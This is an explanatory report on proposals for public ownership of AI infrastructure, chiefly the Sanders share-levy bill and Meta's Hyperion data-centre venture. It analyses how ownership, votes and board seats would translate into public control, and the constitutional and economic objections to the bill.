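# Can public ownership give citizens control of privately developed AI infrastructure?

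## What AI infrastructure is and what it means to control it

AI infrastructure is the equipment and services that companies use to train and run AI models. It includes specialised chips, the data centres that house them, their power supply and the cloud services that rent out computing time. It also includes the largest models, because many other firms build products on them. Private companies own nearly all of this infrastructure. Under public ownership, a state, a city or a fund acting for either would hold shares in those companies or own some of the equipment outright.

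Some people who favour public ownership want the public to collect part of the profits, while others want it to have a say in what the companies build and whom they serve. Ownership can achieve the first aim without the second, since a shareholder can collect dividends without influencing any decisions. The American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act (the Wealth Fund Act), a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced on 18 June 2026, would pursue both aims by giving shares in AI companies to a public fund and the votes to a separate commission. Within the industry, Sarah Friar, chief financial officer of the AI company OpenAI, suggested in late 2025 that a government guarantee could help finance computing infrastructure, then softened the suggestion after criticism, according to Brookings' *OpenAI floats federal support for AI infrastructure* (2025).

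### The layers and who owns them

Brookings counts chips, data centres and cloud platforms as AI infrastructure. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026), which focuses on resources that communities could manage jointly, adds data, models, evaluation and energy. Dividing the infrastructure into chips, data centres, power, cloud and models works well enough for questions of ownership, because somewhat different companies provide each.

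Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the processors that AI companies buy, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes them. Google designs its own processors, called TPUs, which it both uses and sells. The big technology companies own many of the data centres, the buildings that house the processors along with their cooling and cabling, and lease others from specialist developers. Electricity comes mostly from utilities, which in the United States are often investor-owned companies whose plants and prices a state regulator must approve. Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate cloud services, the business of renting out computing capacity, or compute. Some of these same companies develop models, as do laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which own their models' weights (the billions of numbers that training produces) but rent much of the compute that the models run on.

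Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to spend $720–740 billion on capital investment in 2026, and spent over $210 billion between July and September, 84 per cent more than a year earlier (Fitzgerald 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*). *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang 2026) estimates that the year's total will be nearly three times that of two years earlier. Not all of this is for AI. Amazon's cloud division accounted for $51 billion of the company's $79 billion in the third quarter. A public programme of $7 billion a year would equal about one per cent of the four companies' total capital investment.

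Big technology companies no longer comfortably cover their infrastructure spending from their own income. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Amazon's free cash flow, the money left after investment, fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion in a year. Outside investors have therefore become part-owners of much of the new construction, mostly the longer-lived parts. Google told investors that about 65 per cent of its technical spending in the third quarter went on servers and networking equipment, which generally last six years, and 35 per cent on data centres, whose components last between seven and forty. A building's owner may keep it through several generations of chips.

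Owning one layer of AI infrastructure does not by itself give the public control of the others. In *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment*, Lovén (2026) argues that if companies publish their models' weights but the public has no compute of its own, people can inspect the models only as far as the owners of the processors allow. If the public owns compute but the best models stay closed, the public body ends up rationing access to something it does not control. Lovén bases this argument on the structure of the market, not on measurements, and thinks well-designed combinations could avoid both outcomes. Still, the argument is a reason to ask which layer the public would hold under any proposal.

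### Hyperion, a data centre with several masters

Ownership can also be split within a single layer. Meta is building a data centre campus named Hyperion in Richland Parish, Louisiana. Meta (2025) announced in October that it had put the project into a joint venture with funds managed by Blue Owl Capital, an investment firm. The Blue Owl funds own 80 per cent and Meta 20 per cent, and each side committed to pay its share of about $27 billion in development costs. The funds initially contributed about $7 billion in cash. Meta contributed land and unfinished construction, and took out about $3 billion. The budget covers buildings and long-lived power, cooling and connectivity equipment but does not mention servers, which suggests that the tenant supplies its own.

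Most of the money behind the 80 per cent is debt. Beignet Investor LLC issued $27.3 billion of it to finance its partnership with Meta, according to S&P Global Ratings' *Understanding Our 'A+' Rating For Meta & Blue Owl Data Center Megaproject*. The bond manager PIMCO was among the buyers. The Information reported that the rating was one notch below Meta's own, and that the analysts thought the deal itself fairly risky but rated it higher because of Meta's backing. The arrangement also benefits Meta by keeping the debt off its books, as Bloomberg's *Meta's Backstop Is Linchpin for $26 Billion AI Data-Center Deal* (2025) explains.

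Electricity involves another company, the local utility Entergy. In March 2026, Entergy applied to its regulator to build gas plants, solar farms and storage with a total capacity of 4.5 gigawatts, according to 李's *Meta再砸400亿美元，加码路易斯安那州数据中心*, a report on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. Meta said it would pay for the construction of ten new Entergy generating plants.

The venture owns the campus, bondholders have lent most of the money, and Entergy supplies the power. Meta manages the construction and the property, and has leased every building. The original campus was to draw about 2 gigawatts. In July 2026, Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Meta reaches $50 billion investment in 5-gigawatt Louisiana data center* that the plan had grown to 5 gigawatts and $50 billion, so the $27 billion venture accounts for only part of what Meta intends to build there.

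According to Meta's accounts for the first quarter of 2026 (Meta, 2026), the lease starts in 2029. Each building has an initial term of four years, and Meta can renew for up to twenty years in all. The initial terms commit it to about $12.31 billion in rent. Meta also gave the venture a residual value guarantee, a promise about what the buildings will be worth if it leaves. The guaranteed values across the campus start at about $28 billion and fall over time. For example, if one building's guaranteed value were $4 billion when Meta declined to renew, and the building would then sell for $2.5 billion, Meta would owe the venture up to $1.5 billion, provided the guarantee's other conditions held.

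Because of these promises, the ownership percentages are a poor guide to who carries the risk. A 20 per cent share of $27 billion is $5.4 billion, but Meta puts its maximum possible loss on the venture at $45.99 billion, counting rent, the guarantee and its investment. Meta considers a payment under the guarantee improbable.

During the lease, Meta decides what the machines do. Its engineers choose which models to train on the campus, and its executives choose which products get the capacity. The Blue Owl funds receive most of the venture's income but have no evident part in either choice. They do appear to control decisions about remarketing the campus, such as negotiating with later tenants or selling individual buildings. Under American accounting rules, Meta would have to add the venture's debts to its own if, among other things, it had the power to direct the activities that most affect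 the venture's economic results. Meta concluded that those activities are the remarketing decisions and that it does not have power over them.

Meta had an interest in concluding that it does not control the company that owns Hyperion, and it acknowledges that the analysis took significant judgment. The conclusion can still be right even though Meta alone decides what Hyperion computes, because the rule is about the venture's finances and doesn't consider who directs the computing.

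In July 2026 Meta (2026) announced a venture on nearly the same terms with the asset manager BlackRock, for a one-gigawatt campus in El Paso, Texas. BlackRock's funds will own 80 per cent of the venture, and Meta will be the initial sole occupant, on four-year leases with four options to extend.

### What an owner owns

The economists Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart gave the standard account of control through ownership in a 1986 paper, *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*. Because no contract can cover everything that might happen, they distinguish the specific rights that a contract spells out from the residual rights of control, which cover all other decisions about the asset. They define ownership as holding these residual rights. On this view, a landlord who signs a very detailed lease may have few ownership rights left until it ends.

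Hyperion fits the definition closely. The lease gives Meta the use of the campus and the option to renew, so the owners cannot use the end of each four-year term to bargain for a say in what happens inside. Their leftover rights become important if Meta leaves, or after twenty years. A state that bought out the Blue Owl funds tomorrow would be in the same position. It would have had far more influence as a party to the original negotiations, when it could have asked for terms on use, public access to some of the capacity, or emergency shutdown.

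Grossman and Hart argue that ownership has costs as well as benefits, and this applies to public ownership too. When one side acquires the residual rights, the other has less reason to invest, because it may later have to bargain for the return on what it put in. A company that expects a public owner to redirect its data centre halfway through the project may build a smaller one, or build elsewhere. How serious this objection is depends on how much of the value comes from investment that only the company can make, which is probably not very much for a building and a great deal for a frontier model.

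The theory is simplest when the owner is one person. A large company has many thousands of shareholders, who leave the residual rights to a board of directors, which leaves most of them to managers. Discussions of control therefore need a few more terms.

Decision rights let their holder choose or veto what a company does. Cash-flow rights give their holder a claim on the company's profits and value, with or without a vote. Companies can separate the two by issuing different classes of shares. Meta's Class A and Class B shares, for example, have the same claim to dividends but different voting rights. Founders often keep the class with more votes. Garrido-Merchán classifies systems of AI governance by who holds the decision rights: private owners, a regulator, or a community that holds the resource jointly.

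A controlling interest is enough voting power to elect a majority of the board. More than half the votes is normally sufficient. Less than half is often sufficient in practice, because many small shareholders never vote. Suppose one holder has a fraction s of all the votes, and that a fraction t of everyone else's votes turns up at the meeting, all of them hostile. The holder still wins a simple majority if

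s > t(1 − s), which is the same as s > t / (1 + t).

A shareholder with 42 per cent of the votes has a majority of those cast if 70 per cent of the other votes are cast. If only half are, anything over a third is enough, or less if some of the other shareholders vote with it. This control is real but fragile, because a public dispute tends to raise turnout, and the shareholder may lose its majority in the dispute it wanted the majority for.

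Blocking power is the ability to stop a decision but not to impose one. If a company's rules require two-thirds of the votes for a merger, a holder with slightly more than one-third can prevent it. A government can get a veto without buying a large stake by holding a golden share, a special share that lets it refuse specified decisions. A regulator that can withhold a permit has blocking power without owning anything. With only a veto, a government could stop Meta from selling a data center campus but could not make Meta give a university access to the servers there.

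People can also control AI infrastructure without owning shares in it. Whoever administers the servers can grant or refuse access to them, and whoever keeps a model's weights can decide whether to release them. Garrido-Merchán draws on the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig's argument that technical design works as a form of regulation, and treats these controls on access as instruments of government on the same footing as written rules. An owner with every formal right still depends on the people who control access, at least until it can replace them.

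### Three questions, and the chain behind them

These terms allow the same three questions to be asked about a shareholding, a permit, a contract or a public computing centre. Can the public choose who runs the infrastructure? Can it order or block a particular decision? Can citizens dismiss whoever acts for them?

A state fund that held the 80 per cent of Hyperion could probably help to choose the people who run the venture, but Meta manages the property and Meta's staff operate the servers. The fund could refuse to sell a building to a particular buyer, but it could not order a halt to a training run unless the lease allowed it. If the fund instead held a majority of the votes in Meta, it could replace the board, and a new board could replace the managers. That would extend the fund's control to the campus, the servers and the models. The fund would therefore have much more control through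 the tenant than through the landlord. Neither holding, however, would determine whether citizens could dismiss the people who run the fund.

Citizens' control through public ownership depends on a chain of appointments. Voters elect a legislature, which passes the statute that creates a public body. The legislature or the government appoints the body's members. The public body votes the publicly owned shares in a company, helping to elect its board. The board hires and can fire the chief executive, and the managers make the day-to-day decisions. At each step, one group chooses the next but usually has no direct authority over the groups after that.

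Suppose a citizen wants a company with a large public shareholding to stop renting compute to a particular customer. She can write to her representative, who can question the public body that holds the shares or, with a majority, change its statute. The public body can raise the matter with the board or vote against directors at the next annual meeting. The directors can instruct the chief executive, but they may decline, since in most countries they also owe duties to the company and its other shareholders. An election may be years away and the next shareholders' meeting months away, while the company can sign a customer in an afternoon. This process can change the company's leadership and general policy, but it will seldom stop a single decision in time unless the law or a contract already gives someone a veto.

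If ministers can dismiss the members of the public body at will, voters have more direct influence over the company, but a government can also more easily use it to favour its friends or punish a critic. Fixed terms and independent appointments guard against that, but they also protect members who ignore the public. Every arrangement involves this trade-off, and the right one may differ between a body that only collects dividends and one that can decide who gets access to a frontier model.

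Some writers would prefer to remove much of the chain of control. In the commons that Garrido-Merchán describes, most people affected by a rule can help change it, whereas a firm's owners make its rules and regulation sets them by statute. A commons could therefore give users a much more direct say in a shared computing centre than a shareholding would. Lovén doubts that this solves the problem, because a cooperative that distributes compute moves gatekeeping from the capital markets to the people who write its allocation rules, and its members need some way to replace those people.

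## Ways to transfer shares in AI companies to the public

A public body can acquire a company's shares by buying them, accepting them as a gift, or imposing a tax that the company must pay in shares. Governments usually buy shares, but buying half of the American AI industry would cost trillions of dollars. The two proposals that attracted the most attention in the United States in 2026 were a tax and a gift.

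In *Sharing the Algorithm*, the law professors Bearer-Friend and Polcz proposed a one-time tax that AI companies would pay in shares, so that the public would collect part of the profits and have a voice in the boardroom. The economist Dean Baker had earlier suggested replacing the corporate income tax with government ownership of part of every corporation, a proposal cited in Avi-Yonah's *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?* (2026). In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, a New York Times article from early June 2026, Sanders argued that the public deserves a stake because the companies trained their models on other people's books, songs, code and conversations, mostly without permission. Polcz helped draft the bill that Sanders then introduced, according to UC Davis School of Law's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill Based on Professor Polcz's Research*.

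### Which companies would owe the tax

Under the U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, the tax applies to any corporation or partnership whose AI businesses have gross receipts (sales before costs) of more than $200 million a year. Companies under common control count as one, so a company can't avoid the tax by splitting its sales among subsidiaries. Four kinds of activity count as AI business: data centres, computing hardware, models and robotics.

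A data centre counts if its owner uses it to develop or run AI models at scale. It also counts, regardless of its use, if it can draw more than 20 megawatts and has equipment that can either deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack or cool individual components with liquid. The first phase of Meta's Hyperion campus, at about 2 gigawatts, is about 100 times the 20-megawatt threshold. Under the second test, the Treasury would not need to find out what a customer's servers are doing, but the test would also cover a large modern site that mostly runs payroll systems or weather forecasts.

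Hardware means chips, and the computers, networking equipment and storage that contain them, if they are going to an AI data centre or will train or run models at scale. That covers most of what Nvidia sells. A model counts if its training took at least 10^25 arithmetic operations. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second would reach that total in about twelve days. The Treasury would adjust the threshold every year as training methods change. Robotics has no technical threshold. It covers any mechanical system that uses AI to work with some independence in commercial or industrial settings, which could include self-steering tractors.

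Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) lists the large number of companies first among the bill's practical problems. It is also unclear which companies qualify, because the bill covers businesses engaged in activities "related to" data centres, hardware, models or robotics and does not define the phrase. A utility that builds power plants for one data centre, as Entergy plans to do for Hyperion, might or might not qualify. Meta's receipts from AI would be hard to measure, because it earns most of its money from advertising and uses its models largely to run its own products. The bill has no rule for deciding how much of an advertisement's price is a receipt from AI.

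The joint venture that owns Hyperion would probably owe the tax itself. Its business is an AI data centre, and Meta's $12.31 billion of committed rent over initial four-year terms comes to roughly $3 billion a year. The Fund would receive half of the venture's equity, leaving the Blue Owl funds with 40 per cent and Meta with 10. Bondholders would still have the first claim on the rent, and Meta would still direct the computing under its lease.

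To identify the companies that owe the tax, the bill requires large buyers of AI products to report what they bought and from whom, an idea the drafters took from the law article. Sanders's summary of the bill, also titled *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, puts the reporting threshold at $25 million of purchases. The bill also treats some foreign companies as American, such as one that buys an American AI company and ends up mostly owned by the American company's former shareholders. It is less clear whether the tax would reach a manufacturer such as TSMC, which was never American. The definition of a taxable company does not mention nationality, but Congress would struggle to make a Taiwanese company issue shares in violation of Taiwanese law.

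### Paying in new shares

The company pays by issuing new shares to the Treasury, which passes them to the Fund. It may not use existing shares or ones it has bought back, and it must issue the new ones even if its charter limits the number of shares or requires a shareholder vote. *An End to AI Competition?*, a critical analysis from the centre-right think tank American Action Forum, shows that if a company with 100 shares created 50 more for the government, the government would own only a third of the company. The company would have to create 100 new shares to give the government half.

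In general, if there are N shares and the public is to hold a fraction r of the enlarged company, the number of new shares n must satisfy

n / (N + n) = r, so n = rN / (1 − r).

At a rate of 50 per cent, a company would need to create one new share for every existing share. At 5 per cent, a company with 100 shares would need to create only 5.3 more. If a company underpaid, the Treasury would calculate the penalty as though the rate were 60 per cent, or 150 new shares for every 100 existing ones.

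The company must also match every later share issue. For example, after paying the tax, it might want to raise money by selling a new investor a tenth of the company.

| | Existing shareholders | New investor | The Fund | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tax | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| After the tax | 100 | 0 | 100 | 200 |
| After selling a tenth of the company | 100 | 25 | 125 | 250 |

The existing shareholders' stake falls from 50 to 40 per cent. Without the matching rule, the company would have needed to issue only about 22 shares, and the existing shareholders and the Fund would each have ended up with 45 per cent. The rule therefore makes the existing shareholders give up twice as much ownership to raise the same money. It also applies to employees' shares, including options granted before the tax but exercised afterwards. This is a serious drawback in an industry that pays many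 of its engineers partly in shares.

The bill disregards buybacks when calculating what a company owes, so a company could not reduce the tax by buying back shares beforehand. Later buybacks would increase the Fund's stake if the Fund kept its shares. For example, if existing shareholders sold 10 of their 100 shares back to the company, the Fund would hold 100 of the remaining 190, or 52.6 per cent. The Fund would receive each share class in proportion to the existing shares, so it would also start with half the votes. Bearer-Friend and Polcz write that they do not envision handing over a controlling interest, and they leave the rate to politics.

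### Ninety days to separate

Many of the companies that would owe the tax also sell advertising, groceries or office software. According to the law article, taking shares in the whole company would give the public a stake in businesses unrelated to AI. If the company instead moved its AI into a subsidiary and gave the public shares in that, the parent could manipulate the subsidiary's value because no outside shareholders would be monitoring it. The Wealth Fund Act would separate the AI business completely.

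Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, or of a company later crossing the $200 million threshold, the Federal Trade Commission would have to require every covered company to stop all non-AI business. A covered company could not own or lend to other businesses, share directors or officers with a non-AI company, or enter joint ventures with one. Google would have to turn Gemini, its AI model, into an independent company, presumably along with many of its data centres, and the tax would then apply only to that company. If Google missed the deadline, the tax would still be due, though the bill does not explain how a company that does not yet exist would issue shares.

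Ninety days is very little time to separate a company's AI business from its other operations. eBay announced its separation from PayPal in September 2014 and completed it in July 2015, and those two businesses were much easier to tell apart than Amazon's AI and web hosting, which often run in the same data centres.

A separated company also cannot belong to an entity that has any other business. Read literally, this rule would force Microsoft to give up its stake in OpenAI. It might even exclude pension funds and asset managers, whose business is investing. The drafters almost certainly did not intend to exclude these investors, because that would leave few buyers for the private half.

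Moving too quickly would also let the parent companies choose which assets go into the new, half-public companies. Under the separation rules, Google could keep the search engine and phone software through which people reach Gemini, then charge the new company for access. The Fund would own half of a business that depended on Google, but would have no share of Google's profits.

### The $7 trillion and the $1,000

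Sen. Bernie Sanders's office estimated in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the Fund would be worth $7 trillion at current valuations and could pay out 5 per cent a year. That would be $350 billion a year, or a little over $1,000 for each of roughly 340 million people.

The estimate does not list the companies it covers. Matt Bruenig, who founded the left-wing think tank People's Policy Project and supports the bill, puts the transfer at over $1 trillion, counting Anthropic, OpenAI and a spun-off Gemini. Five per cent of $1 trillion is $50 billion, about $150 a person. A Fund of $7 trillion implies AI businesses worth $14 trillion, so Sanders's office must have counted far more than the leading laboratories. Nvidia would supply a large part, since its market value passed $5 trillion in October 2025 and half of that is $2.5 trillion. The rest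 would have to come from other chipmakers, the cloud companies and Meta, and the estimate probably includes a large part of their total value, perhaps all of it. The bill would give the public half of only their AI businesses, and nobody knows what those would be worth on their own.

The tax might also lower a company's valuation, because the company would have to match every new share and its public directors might put other goals ahead of profit. For shares without a market price, the Treasury would use a recent transaction, an appraisal or another reasonable method, so part of the Fund's value would be an official estimate.

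The bill does not guarantee any payments, however highly the shares are valued. It authorises Congress to appropriate 5 per cent of the Fund's average market value each year, less running costs, so Congress would have to pass a separate spending law every time. Congress could spend the money on cheques to households or on health care, housing and education. Annual payments can vary widely. Alaska's oil-funded dividend was $3,284 in 2022 and $1,312 a year later, according to the bill's findings.

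According to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*, Sanders told reporters that the money would come from the companies' dividends and acknowledged that many AI firms are not profitable. A company pays the same dividend on every share of a class, so for each dollar it pays the Fund, it must pay about a dollar to private shareholders. Paying the Fund $350 billion a year would therefore take around $700 billion in dividends, about as much as Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together expect to invest in 2026. Those companies could pay that much only by giving up much of their construction or borrowing heavily, and Amazon's free cash flow was already negative.

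The Fund might instead sell shares to cover its payout. Roll Call reported that it could not, but the text only bars payouts from requiring a sale, which seems to leave the Commission free to sell if it chooses. *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left* (Bearer-Friend and Polcz) argues that the Fund could regularly sell shares without weakening its influence. That is true of small sales, but a Fund that sold 5 per cent of its holding every year would keep only about 60 per cent of its shares after ten years (0.95^10 ≈ 0.60), and its stake in each company would fall from a half to about 30 per cent. Matching new share issues would not restore that stake.

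Borrowing against the shares, which the law article suggests, avoids that loss. It works well only while the shares gain value faster than interest accrues. If the shares fall, the Fund has debts and a shrinking asset. Sanders's office points out that the companies, not the government, would bear any loss in value. The public would have paid nothing for the shares, but households or clinics that had come to depend on the payout would still be hurt by a crash. The Fund would be unusually exposed to one because its holdings would be concentrated in one industry. Bruenig notes that Norway keeps its large stakes in particular companies separate from its diversified oil fund, and thinks the Wealth Fund Act would really create partly state-owned enterprises.

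One advantage of concentrating a fund in AI companies is that it would provide some insurance against job losses from AI. If AI replaces many workers, these companies' profits will probably be high when those workers most need support. A fund spread across the whole economy would provide less of this insurance.

*Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1000 a Month* (2026), published in the libertarian magazine Reason, argues that a company that acts against its financial interests is unlikely to stay profitable enough to support the Fund. This goes too far, since plenty of companies accept some costs and remain profitable, and the Commission must promote solvency among its other goals. Still, every decision to forgo income for jobs or safety would reduce the payout, and the same seven people would have to weigh the payout against those goals.

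### Tax or taking

Congress can tax without compensating the taxpayer, but the Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. If courts treated the share levy as a taking, the government would owe the market value of the shares, about $7 trillion by Sanders's estimate.

Bearer-Friend and Polcz rely on the long history of taxes in kind, which taxpayers pay in goods or labour instead of money. Their main precedent is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Leonard & Leonard v. Earle* (1929). Maryland's oyster beds were running out, and experts had told the legislature that the only practicable remedy was to return empty shells to the beds for young oysters to grow on. The state therefore required oyster packers to hand over 10 per cent of their empty shells, or the market value if the state preferred money. One packer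 refused and sued. The Court held that the Constitution allowed the tax, because Maryland could have demanded 10 per cent of the shells' value in cash, and taking the shells instead was "not materially different" for the packer.

*Leonard* gives the Wealth Fund Act limited support. The case involved a state rather than Congress, and the state took a by-product of little value that went back into the packers' own industry. More importantly, the Court accepted payment in goods because the same tax would have been acceptable in cash. By that reasoning, the Act depends on whether Congress could demand half of a company's value in cash, which the Court did not decide in *Leonard*.

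How closely shares resemble money also matters. The law article acknowledges that fungibility, or interchangeability, is the most substantial hurdle. Some court opinions treat a general liability payable in money as a tax and a demand for one specific asset as a taking. Financial firms usually treat listed shares as nearly equivalent to cash, but no court has settled whether that makes them fungible for this purpose. Never-traded shares in a new Gemini company would be a harder case. The bill also sets the amount owed in shares, with no option to pay money, whereas Maryland could choose either.

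*Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (2026), a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, appeared before the bill's text but addresses the same 50 per cent levy. It argues that stock is property and that seizing half of it is confiscation whatever Congress calls it, because otherwise the government could take half of a family's house as a tax payable in land rights. The post cites *Loretto v. Teleprompter*, in which the Supreme Court found a taking when New York made a building owner give up a small part of a roof for cable equipment. It also stresses that Sanders openly wants control of the companies, which is not the purpose of an ordinary tax.

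Bearer-Friend and Polcz answer that existing shareholders keep all of their shares, which merely lose value. Economically, this is a weak answer, because someone who owns 10 per cent of the company ends up with 5 per cent whether their shares are taken or diluted. Their better reply is that every tax on a company reduces what its shareholders own, so loss of value cannot distinguish a tax from a taking. They cite the tax scholar Glogower (2024) for the features that do. The Wealth Fund Act would apply to a whole class of companies and spend the proceeds on general welfare, which suggests a tax. But it would also demand particular property, shares in the taxpayer itself, which suggests a taking. These criteria don't seem to justify either the blog post's certainty or confidence that the bill would survive.

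A second obstacle is that the Constitution requires a "direct" tax to be apportioned, meaning each state's share of the total must match its share of the population. A state with half a per cent of the population would have to supply $35 billion of a $7 trillion levy, even if no AI company were based there. Glogower calls apportionment impracticable or impossible for a modern tax. If the share levy is a direct tax, it is therefore almost certainly invalid.

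The drafters of the Sanders tax have called it an excise, a tax on an activity, which needs only to be uniform across the country. Past Supreme Court rulings give them some support. For most of the nineteenth century, the Court held that only head taxes and taxes on land were direct, according to a Heritage Foundation essay on the clause. In 1911 it upheld a tax on corporations as an excise on doing business in corporate form. But that tax was based on income, while the Sanders tax is based on the value of the whole company. Bearer-Friend and Polcz themselves write that their tax could count as an excise but would probably resemble a property tax in its economic effect. Opponents of wealth taxes would use that point, because they hold that any tax on the ownership of wealth is direct, a view set out in National Taxpayers Union's *Is a Wealth Tax Constitutional?*

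Glogower thinks the modern Supreme Court has expanded the apportionment rule and protects the rich by giving so much weight to a label. He may be right about the history, but the Court he describes is a threat to the bill. The apportionment objection looks more dangerous than the takings objection, because Congress could fix a taking by paying for the shares, though at ruinous expense, but could not fix an unapportioned direct tax that way.

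### Dilution, investment and innovation

The American Action Forum first objects that dilution would halve every existing shareholder's stake. Supporters don't dispute this. Bearer-Friend and Polcz regard it as the point of the tax, since the cost falls on shareholders in successful technology companies, who can best afford it. Their argument is strongest for founders and early investors. It weakens as the companies list on stock exchanges and pension savers buy shares, often at prices that don't account for such a tax.

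In theory, a one-time tax on existing wealth does little to discourage investment, because the investment has already been made, but this depends on investors believing that the tax won't be repeated. The Wealth Fund Act would keep taking half of each new company as its sales passed $200 million. If a robotics firm worth $4 billion had sales of $195 million, another $6 million in sales would cost its owners $2 billion. They might hold sales down for years or move abroad early. The law article mentions graduated rates, which would make the tax rise more gradually, but the bill has only one rate.

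Bearer-Friend and Polcz concede that the tax would slow AI by making investment less attractive and by letting public representatives delay some kinds of development. They consider both effects small compared with the harms of AI, and believe the returns are high enough to keep investors interested. They cite DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose model impressed the industry in early 2025, as evidence that a large role for the state need not prevent progress, but this evidence is weak because they do not know how closely the state was involved. Whether investors would stay probably depends more on the matching rule and the Commission's behaviour in its first few years than on the initial 50 per cent.

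More broadly, the Forum claims that companies would start to compete for the government's favour. A supplier might care more about its relationship with the White House than about its product, and an AI company with public directors might use them to obtain rules that keep out rivals. In Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity*, Tad DeHaven of the libertarian Cato Institute makes the related point that the government could not remain neutral as part-owner of these companies, because it already buys from them, taxes them and can prosecute them. Bruenig replies that critics accuse state owners both of regulating too little, to protect their investment, and of interfering too much, because they have no money of their own at risk. He argues that the outcome depends on the goals of the officials in charge. This answers the claim that state ownership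 must go wrong in one particular way, but investors still have no assurance about which officials will be in charge.

### The voluntary route

AI companies have also proposed giving the public a stake in AI. OpenAI's *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, published earlier in 2026, called for a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen, including people with no investments, a stake in AI-driven growth. Anthropic suggested national sovereign wealth funds with stakes in AI in a paper on economic policy. Sanders cites both papers as support for the Wealth Fund Act. Both companies support the general idea of a fund, but neither has endorsed giving up half of its shares. According to Roll Call, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in June about cash taxes on AI companies and higher capital gains taxes as ways to pay for a basic income.

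In June, Donald Trump also spoke of giving "pieces" of the industry to the American public and promised that "the public will become very rich" (Zuckerman, *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, 2026). On 2 July, Reuters' *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (2026) cited a Financial Times report that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5 per cent of the company. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* gives a range of 1 to 5 per cent and reports that talks with White House officials had gone on for more than a year.

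At a valuation of $1 trillion, a 5 per cent stake in OpenAI would be worth $50 billion. A 5 per cent annual payout from it would come to $2.5 billion, or about $7 a person. Several companies would have to make similar gifts before the payments became noticeable. A stake that small would also give the public little influence unless it came with special rights, such as a golden share or a board seat.

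A gift of shares avoids the constitutional problems because a company that agrees to it has no taking to challenge. The Volokh Conspiracy post calls the Trump administration's methods less obviously unconstitutional than Sanders's tax, but strongly objects to them, especially where officials use regulatory pressure to obtain consent. Congress would still have a role. Trump ordered his officials in February 2025 to draft plans for a sovereign wealth fund, but according to DeHaven, no formal fund exists and an executive order cannot create one. Paying households from the Treasury would require a law in any case.

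In their essay on the left and taxation, Bearer-Friend and Polcz doubt that the shares would be free. They expect non-voting stakes or revenue-sharing contracts, which officials would negotiate in private and a later administration could cancel, and they suspect that the companies would receive lenient regulation in exchange. Zuckerman similarly warns that a fund might protect AI companies from regulation and from Chinese competition. Neither offers proof of such a bargain, but a company that gives shares to its regulator has an obvious reason to hope for lenient treatment, and the public could not easily check whether it received any.

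By late August, Polcz and Bearer-Friend (2026) were claiming in *An AI Tax Could Be the Great Equalizer America Needs* that there was a bipartisan consensus that the public should co-own AI. There is little agreement on anything more specific. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Sanders in June, soon after the senator announced his plan, and accepted some public ownership in principle, but not 50 per cent. Zuckerman, writing on 24 August, still described the fund as something Trump wanted.

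Bearer-Friend and Polcz reported in the summer that OpenAI and Anthropic had both announced trillion-dollar stock-market listings for the autumn. Anthropic had evidently not listed by mid-November, when The Next Web published *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). Listings would make either route easier, because a market price would replace official appraisals and bring the shares closer to the cash equivalent that the oyster-shell argument requires. They would also add many thousands of ordinary investors to those who would lose money under a 50 per cent tax.

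Congress has not passed the Wealth Fund Act, and Roll Call said in June that passage was unlikely while Republicans controlled both chambers. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and a senator would then have to reintroduce it. Even after the November elections, Trump can veto the bill until his term ends in January 2029, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Most bills also need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes. A budget procedure called reconciliation allows a tax to pass with a simple majority, but senators can strip out provisions whose effect on the budget is merely incidental. The share tax might survive that test. The instructions for the Commission to use its votes to pursue worker welfare and public safety probably would not, so the version of the bill that is easiest to pass would give the public money but little control.

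## How shares turn into votes, board seats and decisions

A public fund that owned shares in a company could help elect its directors but could not give orders to its staff. Directors decide by majority at meetings, and no single director has authority over employees. The board chooses the chief executive, approves the budget and the largest contracts, and can reserve other decisions for itself, such as whether to release a new model. The number of directors the fund could elect would depend on the votes its shares carry.

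### One company, four kinds of public stake

Suppose a company has 100 ordinary shares with one vote each and 10 founder shares with ten votes each, all with the same claim on profits. The founder holds all the founder shares and no ordinary shares, and so owns about 9 per cent of the company (10 of 110 shares) but has half the votes (100 of 200). The company could issue new shares to the public on various terms.

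| Public stake | New shares | Public's share of equity | Public's votes | Founder's votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0% | 0 of 200 | 50% |
| Half of each class | 100 ordinary, 10 founder | 50% | 200 of 400 (50%) | 25% |
| Half the equity, in ordinary shares | 110 ordinary | 50% | 110 of 310 (35%) | 32% |
| 5 per cent, in ordinary shares | 5.8 ordinary | 5% | 5.8 of 205.8 (3%) | 49% |
| Half the equity, in non-voting shares | 110 non-voting | 50% | 0 of 200 | 50% |

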